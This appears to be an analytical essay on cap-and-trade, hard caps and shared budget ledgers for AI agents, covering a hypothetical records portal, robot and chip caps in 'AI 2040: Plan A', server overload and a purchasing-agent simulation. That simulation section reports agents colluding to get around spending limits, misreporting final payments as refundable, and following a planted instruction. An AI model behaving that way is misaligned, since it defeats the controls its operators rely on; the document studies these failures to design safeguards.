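| More than 1,096 million | The reserve withholds 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve withholds the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | No change |
| Less than 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

At the end of 2024, about 1,148 million allowances were in circulation, so the reserve withheld about 276 million between September 2025 and August 2026. In January 2023, about 2.5 billion allowances in the reserve became permanently void, enough to cover more than a year of emissions from the market's power stations and factories. Under a separate rule, the reserve releases 75 million allowances if the average price over six months is more than 2.4 times the average of the two years before.

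The surplus can be a misleading signal. Firms may hold spare allowances because the cap is too loose or because they expect a shortage. In 2022, the price averaged about €80, yet the surplus was over 1.1 billion, and the reserve then withheld another 272 million.

The European timetable would be too slow for agents. A drop in demand in January 2025 would not affect the auctions until September 2026. The portal's allowances also expire every night, so no surplus builds up, and the agency would have to adjust the cap based on the price. It might raise the cap by 5% whenever the week's average price was above $4. If A's value rose to 13 − *x*, the price would start at $4.50, and after two increases it would be just under $4 with a cap of about 11 million, close to the best total. But operators would know the rule, and a group of them could bid the price above $4 for a week to get a larger cap.

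*AI 2040: Plan A* would leave consumer chips uncapped unless production seemed on course to reach about twice its current level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Somebody could in theory collect these chips and use them to train a dangerous model. If production seemed likely to reach that level, regulators might introduce cap-and-trade for the chips, require a redesign that made them useless for training, or cap only the chips without the redesign.

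### The cap in *AI 2040: Plan A*

Plan A also contains the most specific cap that anyone has proposed for AI. The AI Futures Project published this scenario about a deal between the United States and China in July 2026. It describes policies its six authors would like to see and the effects they expect those policies to have.

In the story, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they all monitor, and let their production of robots and computing hardware grow no more than fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 allows 80 million robots and computing hardware equivalent to 5 billion H100 chips. By then permits have become the main limit on growth, which is why the price is about $200,000 per robot. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, instead give a growth rate of one doubling a year, possibly because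 they mean the whole economy rather than the machines. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies production by 1,024, while a yearly doubling multiplies it by 32.

The harm that this cap is meant to limit depends partly on how the two countries compare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would have risen ninefold, and America could easily crush China. A tax on robots would not prevent this, because the country with the more profitable robots would pay the tax and keep building. This is the kind of reason Weitzman gives for fixing quantities, but it does not explain why the figure should be fourfold rather than threefold or fivefold.

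A cap has an effect only if production would otherwise exceed it. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* suggests, based on growth in the most comparable industries, that output could double every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for mature types. Plan A would allow a doubling every 6 months, so mature types would stay well within the limit and a permit to build one would be worth little. The supply of high-precision gears also limits humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year for now. Epoch AI is unsure whether its comparisons are too optimistic or too pessimistic. They come from industries that people built, whereas Plan A assumes that AI and robots will build the factories. The $200,000 price depends on that assumption.

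Several critics reject Plan A. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032. He thinks the plan's economic model moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace almost all labour. He also objects that caps on computing and robots would create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning income that people receive only because the state limits supply. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that he does not engage with the plan's detailed case for fast growth. One of its authors adds in the comments that cap-and-trade is the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate production and hardly amounts to central planning.

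The reply about cap-and-trade is right about how permits change hands, but Krier's complaint is also about who decides how many to issue. The permits would create rents too. At $200,000 each, permits for 10 million robots would be worth $2 trillion, and the plan depends on such revenue to pay citizens a dividend. If growth is slower, the cap will do little harm, but the permits will bring in little money.

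The blogger at Bayesian Investor largely endorses the plan but expects the American economy to grow by 30% to 60% a year under the restrictions likely to apply, whereas the scenario assumes a little over 80% a year from 2033. He still thinks the robot cap would slow growth significantly, and he suggests leaving it out of the main deal for a year or two. But he also considers 2032 rather late for a cap that is supposed to soften the shock to jobs, since he expects a large shock by about 2031. He expects Democrats to demand a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to create wealth. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long review of the responses, also calls the economic forecasts too optimistic but argues that the plan would survive much slower growth. That seems right for the deal on AI research but is less clear for the robot cap, which would have no purpose if production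 stayed below it.

Another objection is that the cap on computing is too generous. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) summarises Tom Davidson's criticism that regulators would keep a growing stock of chips away from research into more capable AI, but companies could quickly switch the chips to that research if the deal broke down. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that a version that mainly limited computing hardware would be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo replies, in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, that if the deal collapses, the countries should destroy the data centres built since it began. The fourfold rate is therefore safe only if that threat is credible. A later proposal by Dean and Larsen would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing from January 2027, which they estimate would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. Because the limit is a share, a company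 that quadrupled its hardware could also quadruple the computing it used for such research.

### Dividing the cap and defining a robot

The United States and China would have to divide a joint cap between them, and Bayesian Investor expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China would resist a per-capita limit because it would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would resist a limit based on the number of robots each country already has because it would preserve that lead. He sees no obvious compromise.

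Trade would help less here than on the portal. B sells allowances to A because B doesn't mind how many requests A makes. A government that fears its rival's robots would refuse to sell permits to that rival at almost any price, so each country would probably keep the share it started with.

The two sides would also have to revise the cap as they learned more. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling disputes over what to permit. In the story, the two presidents shout at each other on the telephone until they agree to ban a training method. The critique adds that any procedure acceptable to one country would tend to be unacceptable to the other. One of the plan's authors replies that they debated how much structure to prescribe, would welcome a better design, and still think case-by-case bargaining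 is better than no deal. For the robot cap, a formula like the one in the European reserve might be easier to defend, because the countries would have to agree on it only once. But they would have no shared courts or parliament to uphold it, as the European Union does.

Other critics doubt that China would sign a deal that fixed American superiority in place. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* concedes that agreement would be hard to reach, but points out that the scenario shifts the countries' shares of robots over time, which suggests its authors have considered the problem.

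Bayesian Investor also expects disputes over the definition of a robot, which neither the reply to Krier nor the reply about procedures addresses. Because the permits limit the number of robots rather than the work they do, better models would loosen the cap. If the cap let robot production grow fourfold a year and each year's model were 50% more productive than the last, the work that each year's new robots could do would grow sixfold a year.

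## Hard caps for harms that begin at a threshold

A price ceiling suits the portal as long as traffic above the cap only makes people wait longer. But if a surge can take the portal down, selling extra allowances at $4 may cause the outage the agency wanted to prevent. Under a hard cap, the agency sells no extra allowances at any price. The evidence on when to use a hard cap comes from server engineering, stock-market rules, two environmental markets and one simulation of purchasing agents.

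### Surges that outlast their cause

Threshold harm is small below some level of total activity and rises sharply above it. Engineers have studied it most closely in servers. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds sends its request again, up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue is still full and the server does almost no useful work. The repeated requests keep the queue so long that new requests also wait more than 9 seconds, so clients repeat those too.

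Without the repeats, the server would clear a queue of 100 in about 200 seconds, because it can answer half a request a second more than it receives. The repeats prevent it from recovering without intervention. When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals to 8 a second after the spike, the queue cleared quickly.

Engineers call this a metastable failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a survey of 22 such failures at 11 organisations. It also cites a count that attributes at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service in a decade to metastable failures. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators often have to restart the system or cut off its communications to end such a failure. In the paper's model, a server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30 recovers from one surge after a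 brief disruption, but another surge makes its backlog grow without limit.

They also show that better software can remove the threshold. The failure disappears if clients wait longer after each unanswered attempt, or if the server answers new requests before repeated ones. Either change would be far cheaper than a market in allowances, so the agency that runs the portal should try them first.

### Rate and accumulated total

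On a server, the harm depends on the rate of activity. The portal can easily handle 10 million requests spread over a day, but not 10 million in an hour. Other harms depend on an accumulated total. A court that can decide 1,000 claims a month and receives 1,100 looks only slightly overloaded in any one month, but its backlog grows by 100 claims every month. If serious harm begins at a three-month wait, or a backlog of 3,000 claims, the court reaches that point after two and a half years, and no single day's filings are the cause.

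A cap for this court has to take account of the backlog. If *S* claims are waiting, the court can accept 1,000 + (3,000 − *S*) new ones in the coming month. That is 1,100 when 2,900 are waiting, and 1,000 once the backlog has reached 3,000. A cap that reset to 1,100 every month would let the backlog pass 3,000 even if nobody exceeded the cap. Some totals never go down. Nobody can call back a leaked medical file, so a budget for leaked files should not refill.

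Economists call the rate a flow and the accumulated total a stock. In *Taxes Versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, Karp and Hoel (1998) extended the comparison to harm from a stock and found that Weitzman's comparison of slopes still matters. In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer (2000) conclude that a price is better whenever the best policy cuts activity by less than about 40%, except for stocks that start at less than twenty times the yearly flow. The court's critical backlog is a quarter of a year's filings, so the usual preference for pricing carbon rather than capping it may not apply to the backlog.

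### Four premises

The argument for a hard cap runs as follows:

1. Harm rises sharply once total activity passes a certain level.
2. The regulator knows roughly where that level is.
3. Passing it costs far more than the activity that the cap prevents.
4. Somebody can measure the activity quickly enough to stop it in time.

If all four hold, the regulator should keep the total below that level, however much operators would pay to exceed it.

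A threshold exists for servers whose clients retry, but it is doubtful for many of the harms that agents do to public offices. A clerk who receives 10% more records requests answers them somewhat later, but the office does not suddenly stop working. A limit that an organisation sets for itself is not necessarily a threshold either. A firm may decide to tolerate losses of up to $250,000 a day, but a loss of $251,000 is hardly worse than one of $249,000.

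**Does the regulator know where the threshold is?** Weitzman's formula assumes that the marginal cost and benefit curves are straight lines, so a harm that begins at a threshold needs a separate calculation. Suppose an outage of the portal costs $45,000, including the value of the requests that go unanswered. The agency knows only the range in which the threshold lies and considers every point in that range equally likely.

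If the threshold lies between 11 and 13 million requests a day, each million above 11 million adds 50 percentage points to the chance of an outage. The expected harm is $22.50 per thousand requests, which is more than any thousand requests are worth. If the threshold lies between 5 and 20 million, each extra million in that range adds about 6.7 percentage points, or $3 of expected harm per thousand requests. The table shows the best total in each case for three levels of demand.

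| Value of A's *x*-th million ($ per thousand) | Best total if the threshold is between 11 and 13 million | Best total if it is between 5 and 20 million | Total under a charge of $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 − *x* | 11 million | 7 million | 7 million |
| 10 − *x* | 11 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 13 − *x* | 11 million | 13 million | 13 million |

With the narrow range, a hard cap of 11 million is right every day, and the $3 charge would guarantee an outage on the busiest day. With the wide range, the charge is right every day, and any fixed cap is wrong on at least two of the three. Harm jumps just as sharply at the threshold in both cases. But when the agency doesn't know where in a wide range the threshold lies, the expected harm rises evenly with activity, which favours a charge over a cap.

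That conclusion depends on the size of the disaster. Weitzman's *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* gives numerical examples of how limits on greenhouse gases can serve as insurance when the damage might be far worse than standard estimates. If an outage of the portal cost $450,000 instead of $45,000, the expected harm would be $30 per thousand requests even with the wide range. The best total would then be 5 million on all three days, the bottom of the range. On an ordinary day, this would cost the operators $21,250 in lost requests compared with a cap of 10 million. Better knowledge of the threshold would save most of that.

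Tipping points are easier to find for servers than for most systems because owners can test their servers. But a single load test can take a day or more, and Alvaro and colleagues place the tipping point of their simple server anywhere from 65 to 100 waiting requests, depending on the method. Nobody has even a range for broader dangers. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes hard ceilings on how independently and persistently an AI system may pursue its goals, but researchers would first have to find the level at which the danger begins. The ceilings would also apply to each system separately, so enough permitted agents could still overload a portal together.

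If passing the threshold does much more harm than staying below it, almost any policy that keeps the total down is worth having, and the choice between a cap and a charge may matter less than it seems. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, simulated climate policy with catastrophic damage. Both prices and quantity limits brought large gains over doing nothing, and the two never differed by more than 10%. But governments have years to correct a carbon tax that is too low, whereas agents could overwhelm a portal within minutes of a change in demand, long before the agency had raised its charge.

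**Is measurement fast enough?** The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faced this question when brokers let customers' trading programs send orders directly to exchanges. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) considers a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A daily or even hourly count would be too slow to stop such a program.

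### A daily cap used up in five hours

The portal's cap of 10 million requests a day has the same weakness. Operators could send all 10 million between nine in the morning and two in the afternoon, at 2 million an hour. The portal can serve only 500,000 an hour, so it would have answered at most 2.5 million by two o'clock. The other 7.5 million would take another 15 hours if no one resent them. More likely, agents would repeat their requests and the portal would stall. Every operator would still have enough allowances at the end of the day, unless the agency also required allowances for the repeats.

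An hourly cap of about 417,000 requests would allow the same daily total. But operators could send a whole hour's requests in one minute, at 50 times the rate the portal can serve.

The right length for the period follows from how long clients are willing to wait. Let the portal serve *μ* requests a second, let the cap allow an average of *c* a second, and let each compliance period last *T* seconds. In the worst case, operators send everything they are allowed at the very end of one period and again at the very start of the next. Then 2*cT* requests arrive almost at once, and the last of them waits 2*cT*/*μ* seconds. If clients give up and try again after *τ* seconds, the portal is safe only if

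*T* < *τμ* / 2*c*.

For the portal, *μ*/*c* is 12 million divided by 10 million, or 1.2. If clients give up after 30 seconds, the period must be shorter than 18 seconds. The agency could double this bound to 36 seconds with a rolling limit, which applies to every stretch of that length, not just those that begin at set times.

Even a period of 18 seconds may be too long for the portal. By the same reasoning, the simulated server should tip into overload at a queue of 90 requests, which take 9 seconds to answer, but the lowest estimate of its tipping point was 65. Reducing the portal's period in the same proportion would shorten it to 13 seconds. A court can use a much longer period. If it starts without a backlog, has just enough capacity for the permitted claims and can tolerate a wait of three months, about six weeks would do.

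Few operators would want to buy allowances for one 18-second period after another. They could instead hold shares of a limit that changes, as coal mines and power stations do on the Hunter River in Australia. *How the Hunter River Salinity Trading Scheme works*, from the New South Wales environmental regulator (NSW EPA), describes how they share the right to release salty water. There are 1,000 credits, and each lets its holder release 0.1% of the salt the river can take that day.

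The scheme treats the water that passes the town of Singleton in one day as a block. Its operator measures the flow and salinity of each block and announces in advance how much salt the block can take. If a block can take 112 tonnes, a site with 45 credits may release 5.04 tonnes, or 7.28 tonnes if it buys 20 more credits. When the river is low, nobody may release anything. Holders can trade credits online for one block or for many, according to NSW EPA's *Salt credits*.

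According to NSW EPA's *Hunter River Salinity Trading Scheme 2024–25 Performance Report*, the river's salinity stayed within the permitted range whenever the scheme allowed releases in the year to June 2025. Releases were possible on 62 days. The operator issued 80 announcements, 14 of which raised an earlier limit because more rain fell than expected. On ten occasions it reduced the amount of salt each credit allowed in one part of the river, to keep that part below its salinity target. The year was not a severe test, however, because participants used only 61 of 165 opportunities to release salt and released none on the ten occasions when credits were reduced.

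The portal could use shares in the same way. An operator with 7 million of the day's 10 million allowances would get 70% of each 18-second period, or about 1,460 of 2,080 requests. If part of the portal broke down, every operator's number of requests would shrink in proportion. An operator that needed most of its requests in the morning would have to swap its afternoon share for another operator's morning share.

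Texas instead separates the market from the short-term limit. Chemical plants around Houston trade yearly allowances for gases that quickly form ozone, and a separate rule limits each site's hourly emissions. The Texas Administrative Code sets that limit at 1,200 pounds per hour for sites in Harris County, which includes Houston. Emissions above the limit break the law but do not use up allowances. The EPA's *Approval and Promulgation of State Implementation Plans; Texas* (2006) explains that if one accident could use up a plant's allowances for the whole year, cautious operators would keep all their spare allowances as insurance, leaving little to trade.

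Environmental groups objected that a company could then have the worst accident of the year and still be a major seller of allowances. The EPA considered this unlikely. The largest yearly allocation averages about 101 pounds an hour, a twelfth of the hourly limit, so no plant could emit near the limit for long and have allowances left to sell. This reasoning applies better to sustained emissions than to a single accident, which only the penalty deters.

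The Texan rule limits each site separately, so several sites could all emit 1,200 pounds in the same hour. This gap would matter more for agents because they often respond to the same event, while industrial accidents rarely coincide. A portal would need a limit on the total in each short period, as the river has.

### How much room to leave below the threshold

Texas set its yearly cap with a safety margin of 5%, but a server needs a larger one. The simulated server normally ran 5% below capacity and could not recover from the surge, but it recovered quickly once its load was 20% below capacity. The portal's cap leaves about 17% of its capacity free. That would be enough on a day when a fault cut capacity to 450,000 requests an hour and the meter missed enough requests to put true traffic 6% above the count. The highest safe cap would then be 450,000/1.06, or about 425,000 requests an hour,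 slightly above the 417,000 that the cap allows on average.

The margin costs the operators $5,000 a day, because raising the cap from 10 million to 12 million would bring their daily total to $64,000. But if running at full capacity brought the portal down one day in every 13, the operators would lose about as much as they gained from the higher cap, even before counting the harm to anyone else.

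### Permission before the act

A carbon market can settle its accounts months after the emissions because the timing of emissions within a year makes little difference to the climate. If a surge of requests crashes a server, a fine afterward may deter the next surge but can't prevent the crash. The portal therefore has to check the allowances before it accepts a request, and refuse or delay any request that would take the total over the limit.

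Such checks are simple when every request counts the same. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that sits between a group of agents and the model provider they share. It counts the requests in progress, admits a new one if the count is below the maximum and otherwise makes it wait.

Hard caps are more difficult to enforce when nobody knows in advance how much of the limit an action will use. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026) simulates agents that share a limit on tokens in every 60-second window. A planner schedules their work to fit the limit, but the provider still refuses some requests because agents use more or fewer tokens than planned. The usual remedy is to reserve a cautiously high amount before the action and return any unused part afterwards.

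A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers to check orders against set limits before sending them to an exchange. Knight Capital's case shows what can happen without such a check. On 1 August 2012, a software error turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades within 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The rule requiring firms to check orders beforehand was already in force, so a legal duty does not guarantee that a firm can carry out the checks. A regulator of AI agents would have to test whether the checks work.

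### Fifty purchasing agents with one budget

The most direct evidence on agents comes from the simulation by Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler. In it, a firm runs 50 purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it may order. A typical order is worth about $15,000. The firm can recover 75% of an order's value on average by undoing the purchase, and it counts the remaining 25% as exposed to loss. It tolerates up to $250,000 of this exposure per trading day.

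The simulated day has 1,000 time steps, and during 50 of them a price alert makes each agent 100 times as likely to propose a purchase. That works out to about 125 proposed purchases during the alert and 24 during the rest of the day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the day 300 times with individual limits only and 300 times with a shared ledger. The ledger reserved 52% of each order's value and blocked any order that would take the total over $250,000.

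With individual limits, the firm exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, 2.4-fold on average, even though every order was permitted. With the shared ledger, the firm always stayed within it, and its exposure averaged about 48% of the tolerance because the average loss was about half the charge.

| Number of agents | Exposure with individual limits (multiple of tolerance) | Exposure with the shared ledger (multiple of tolerance) |
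|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

The 48-fold figure partly reflects the design, since a firm with 1,000 agents would probably tolerate more than $250,000. But tighter individual limits would not have been a good substitute for the shared ledger, because dividing the budget equally among 50 agents gives each $5,000, less than the roughly $7,800 that a typical order uses. The ledger lets whichever agents need the budget use it.

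Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once the observed loss reaches the tolerance. With no delay in observing losses, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 steps, the length of the whole alert, it reached 2.2 times, barely less than with no breaker.

**Blocked work.** The ledger allowed every routine purchase before the alert but only 14% during it. Once the agents used up the budget, ordinary work also stopped until the next day. Doubling the budget left more room, but the firm then exceeded its tolerance in up to a third of the runs. Letting a supervisor approve up to 50 further actions worked better. This restored 93% of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure that the firm had knowingly accepted. The simulation did not count the profit lost on blocked purchases, although buying quickly may have made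 sense for each agent.

When some purchases were refundable and others final, a ledger that weighted purchases by risk allowed 1.8 times as much purchasing, by value, as one that counted every order at full price, and 1.7 times as much as the best of the other shared caps. The advantage fell to 1.2 times as the types of purchase became more alike, so risk weights are most useful where actions differ greatly.

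A shared budget lets some agents take more than their share. In one test, colluding agents trying to get around the limits moved $459,000, but only $200,000 when no agent could use more than 5% of the budget. In another test, one group of agents went out of control, and a well-behaved group could complete only 48% of its work. Giving each group its own budget raised this to 89%.

**Replenishment.** When the budget refilled each period, a harmful campaign spread over three periods got 72% of its actions through. A single budget for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either stopped nearly everything or made no difference. As with the court's backlog, short periods control bursts, but a campaign can be spread across several periods.

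When the ledger charged half the correct amount, the firm exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs, with no warning. When it charged four times too much, only 5% of proposed purchases by value went through. That mistake is harmful too, but somebody would soon notice it. When colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable, the firm exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs.

Correlated losses caused a similar failure even when every charge was right for an ordinary day. In one test, the alert also made purchases harder to undo, so the firm recovered 25% of their value instead of 75%. Each order then lost 75% of its value on average, while the ledger still charged 52%. The firm exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed it within budget. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the software detected the alert almost immediately. With a delay of five steps,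 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was as bad as never detecting the alert.

There is some evidence that agents act alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 records of agents working on two public benchmarks. When agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. The agents worked separately, so the records show a shared tendency rather than a real surge.

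The ledger took 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a charge, but it ran on one machine that kept no permanent record. Services on different machines would have to coordinate before each risky action, which takes longer and can fail.

The agents could not trade their budgets, so the study tests caps but not markets. The ledger processed orders as they arrived, so a trivial purchase early in the alert could use up money needed for a vital one a moment later. Trading might have moved the money to the more valuable purchase if the agents could have agreed on a price before the alert ended.

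## Auctioning allowances or giving them to incumbents

Before operators can trade allowances, the regulator has to distribute them, either by auctioning them or by giving them away, usually to incumbents (operators already active when the scheme begins). Economists have a theorem about how much this choice matters, and carbon markets have tried both methods. For AI, the evidence consists of a few proposals and one small experiment.

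### Three ways to issue 10 million allowances

In an auction, each operator states how many allowances it would buy at each price, and the agency charges everyone the price at which the bids add up to the cap. On the portal, that price is $3 per thousand, so the agency collects $30,000 each day, $21,000 from A and $9,000 from B.

Grandfathering gives companies free allowances in proportion to their past activity. Bornstein and Bedi multiply a company's activity in some earlier period by a fraction γ, which the regulator lowers over time. The portal received 16 million requests a day before the cap of 10 million, so γ is 10/16, or 0.625. A gets 6.25 million allowances and B gets 3.75 million. A then buys 0.75 million from B for $2,250, so A uses 7 million and B uses 3 million, as under the auction.

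Benchmarking gives allowances away in proportion to output, at a set rate per unit. A carbon market might give a steelmaker a fixed number of allowances for every ton of steel, so that a mill with lower emissions per ton has some left to sell. According to Bornstein and Bedi, this is the most common way to give allowances away. California has set its rates at 90% of the industry average, and the European Union has set its rates at the level of the best tenth of producers.

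The next table shows what each party gains in a day, after payments for allowances. In every row with a cap, A ends up making 7 million requests and B 3 million.

| First owners of the allowances | A's gain ($) | B's gain ($) | Agency's revenue ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency, which auctions them | 24,500 | 4,500 | 30,000 |
| A 6.25 million, B 3.75 million (grandfathering) | 43,250 | 15,750 | 0 |
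| A 5 million, B 5 million | 39,500 | 19,500 | 0 |
| A 10 million, B none | 54,500 | 4,500 | 0 |
| No cap, if the portal could serve everything | 50,000 | 18,000 | 0 |

All four divisions produce the same $59,000 and differ only in who gets it. If A receives every allowance, it is richer with the cap than without it.

Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved the general result. He started from Kenneth Arrow's observation that markets could in principle handle pollution if there were a separate one for the harm each polluter does to each victim, but each would have only one buyer and one seller. Licences that many polluters can trade avoid this problem. If each licence covers pollution at a particular place, trade leads to the cheapest outcome from any starting division. If firms instead trade a general licence to emit while each place has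 its own limit, only some starting divisions lead to that outcome. The starting division therefore does not affect whether a market for requests to one portal reaches the cheapest outcome, but it might in a national market with a local limit for every town clerk.

Hahn and Stavins (2011), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this result the independence property. It means a legislature can use free allowances to win support without changing the total or wasting any of it. They found evidence for the property in some past schemes but not all.

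### When first ownership matters

The property fails if trading is expensive. For example, a broker might charge $2 for every thousand allowances traded. After grandfathering, A would pay $3.75 for another thousand, and B would sell a thousand for no less than $2.25. The $1.50 gap doesn't cover the fee, so they don't trade, and use stays at 6.25 million for A and 3.75 million for B. After an equal split, they trade until A has 6 million and B has 4 million. If A starts with all the allowances, they trade until A has 8 million and B has 2 million. An auction without brokers would allocate the allowances efficiently from the start.

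A shortage of cash has a similar effect, but it is an argument against auctioning. If B is a charity that can spend only $6,000 a day, it can't afford 3 million allowances at $3 per thousand. The auction price falls to about $2.45 per thousand, B gets 2.45 million allowances and A gets 7.55 million. If the allowances had been given out free, B would have had more than enough and could have sold the surplus.

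The property also fails when the number of free allowances depends on what an operator does later. Suppose the agency gives A half an allowance for every request it makes, auctions the rest of the 10 million, and gives B nothing. A request now costs A only half the allowance price, so the market clears when

(10 − *p*/2) + (6 − *p*) = 10, so *p* = 4.

A makes 8 million requests and B makes 2 million, which lowers their total value from $59,000 to $58,000. If the agency treated both operators this way, the price would double to $6, and A and B would return to 7 million and 3 million requests. Free allowances tied to activity therefore distort the outcome when some operators get more of them than others.

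An operator large enough to move the price may hold on to allowances it should sell, and an operator may use its allowances without considering whether to sell some.

### Windfall profits

Requests still cost an operator something when it gets its allowances for free, because it could have sold each allowance it uses at the market price. Where customers will bear a higher price, the operator passes this cost on to them.

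Suppose A and B each stand for many competing firms that look up records for paying customers at almost no expense. Before the cap, competition keeps their fees near zero and customers get the whole $68,000 of value. Under the cap, customers pay $3 per thousand requests, or $30,000 a day, and keep a gain of $29,000, which is $39,000 less than before. If the agency grandfathered the allowances, the firms keep the $30,000 without having earned it, which economists call a windfall profit. If the agency auctioned them, customers pay the same fees, but the agency collects the money and can return it.

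European power companies made windfall profits after 2005 because governments gave them nearly all their allowances free, and the companies still added the price of carbon to the price of electricity. Since 2013, most of them have had to buy their allowances.

### The race to build a baseline

Grandfathering also rewards operators for sending wasteful requests during the period used to set their shares. Suppose the agency announces in January that it will divide the allowances according to February's traffic. B normally sends 6 million requests a day. If it adds 4 million junk requests a day in February, it matches A, and its share rises from 3.75 million allowances to 5 million. The extra 1.25 million are worth $3,750 a day for as long as the scheme lasts.

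A can see this too. If A doubles its traffic to 20 million requests a day before the cap begins, and B doubles its own to 12 million, their shares are back where they started, but the portal now receives 32 million requests a day.

The regulator can prevent the race by choosing a baseline period that ended before anyone expected a scheme. That works well enough for power stations, which change slowly, but a year-old record of agent traffic might include operators that have since closed and understate others that have grown tenfold. If the regulator updates the baseline to keep it fair, the race starts again.

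Updating may also explain why grandfathering encouraged less investment in efficient technology than benchmarking did in some research that Bornstein and Bedi cite. A firm has less reason to economise if it expects that using less now will reduce the number of allowances it receives later. If its baseline were permanently fixed, it would gain as much from saving an allowance as it would under an auction.

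### What the revenue could pay for

The agency that runs the portal could spend its $30,000 a day in revenue on servers, or on compensating people whose searches the agents slow down. But an agency that depends on this revenue has a reason not to expand the portal, because allowances would be worth nothing once the portal could serve all 16 million requests.

The agency also has a reason to choose the wrong cap. With a cap of *Q* million requests, revenue is *Q* × (8 − *Q*/2) thousand dollars, which peaks at 8 million requests. The agency would then collect $32,000, an increase of $2,000. But under the gradual harm described earlier, where delays begin at 7 million requests, the net gain to society would fall by $3,000, from $54,500 to $51,500.

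The most ambitious plan for such revenue is the dividend in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Governments would sell the permits "to the highest bidder", according to a passage quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the 2032 dividend at $45,000. Rising unemployment makes the dividend necessary. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37.

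The figures are at least consistent with each other. Paying $45,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $15 trillion. Permits for 80 million robots at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion if the government sold all of them in that year, and computing permits would add more.

*Redistributive Policies* likens the permits to a capital tax and the dividend to a basic income. Together they would reduce income inequality but leave the same few owners with the robots and computers. The paper favours universal basic capital instead, under which everyone owns a share of the capital but cannot sell it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Ho (2026) discusses a related worry that cash transfers may not last because they give citizens too little control over capital.

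The comparison with a capital tax leaves out timing. A tax on capital income brings in money every year a robot works, while a building permit brings in money once. The dividend would depend on how many robots companies want to build each year and how scarce the permits are. If construction slowed, the dividend would fall even though existing robots kept earning as much as before.

### Bornstein and Bedi's formula for AI inference

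Bornstein and Bedi would give away all the allowances in their scheme, which covers the power used to run trained models for customers (inference). They estimate that OpenAI used about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion prompts. At that rate, the company would need about 35 one-megawatt allowances.

A company's allocation is

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*.

In this formula, *A* is the company's number of allowances, *O* is its output in operations (single steps of arithmetic), and *B* is the benchmark, the power that an operation should need. *A* and *B* do not refer to the portal's two operators here. *C* is an assistance factor, normally 1. The regulator could raise it for a company that uses hydropower or might move abroad, and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels, broke the rules last year or abused a monopoly.

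The formula does not limit the total number of allowances. A company that needs *E* units of power per operation may carry out *A*/*E* operations. For a company at the benchmark, with *C* = 1, that number is *O*, however large *O* is. If every company doubles its computation, the regulator issues twice as many allowances. The formula therefore has the same gap that Bornstein and Bedi criticise in credit programmes. The regulator could close it by scaling all allocations by the same factor until they add up to a fixed cap.

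They expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and the number of operations to fall with it. But if *B* and *E* both halve, *A*/*E* stays the same, and companies carry out just as many operations with half the power.

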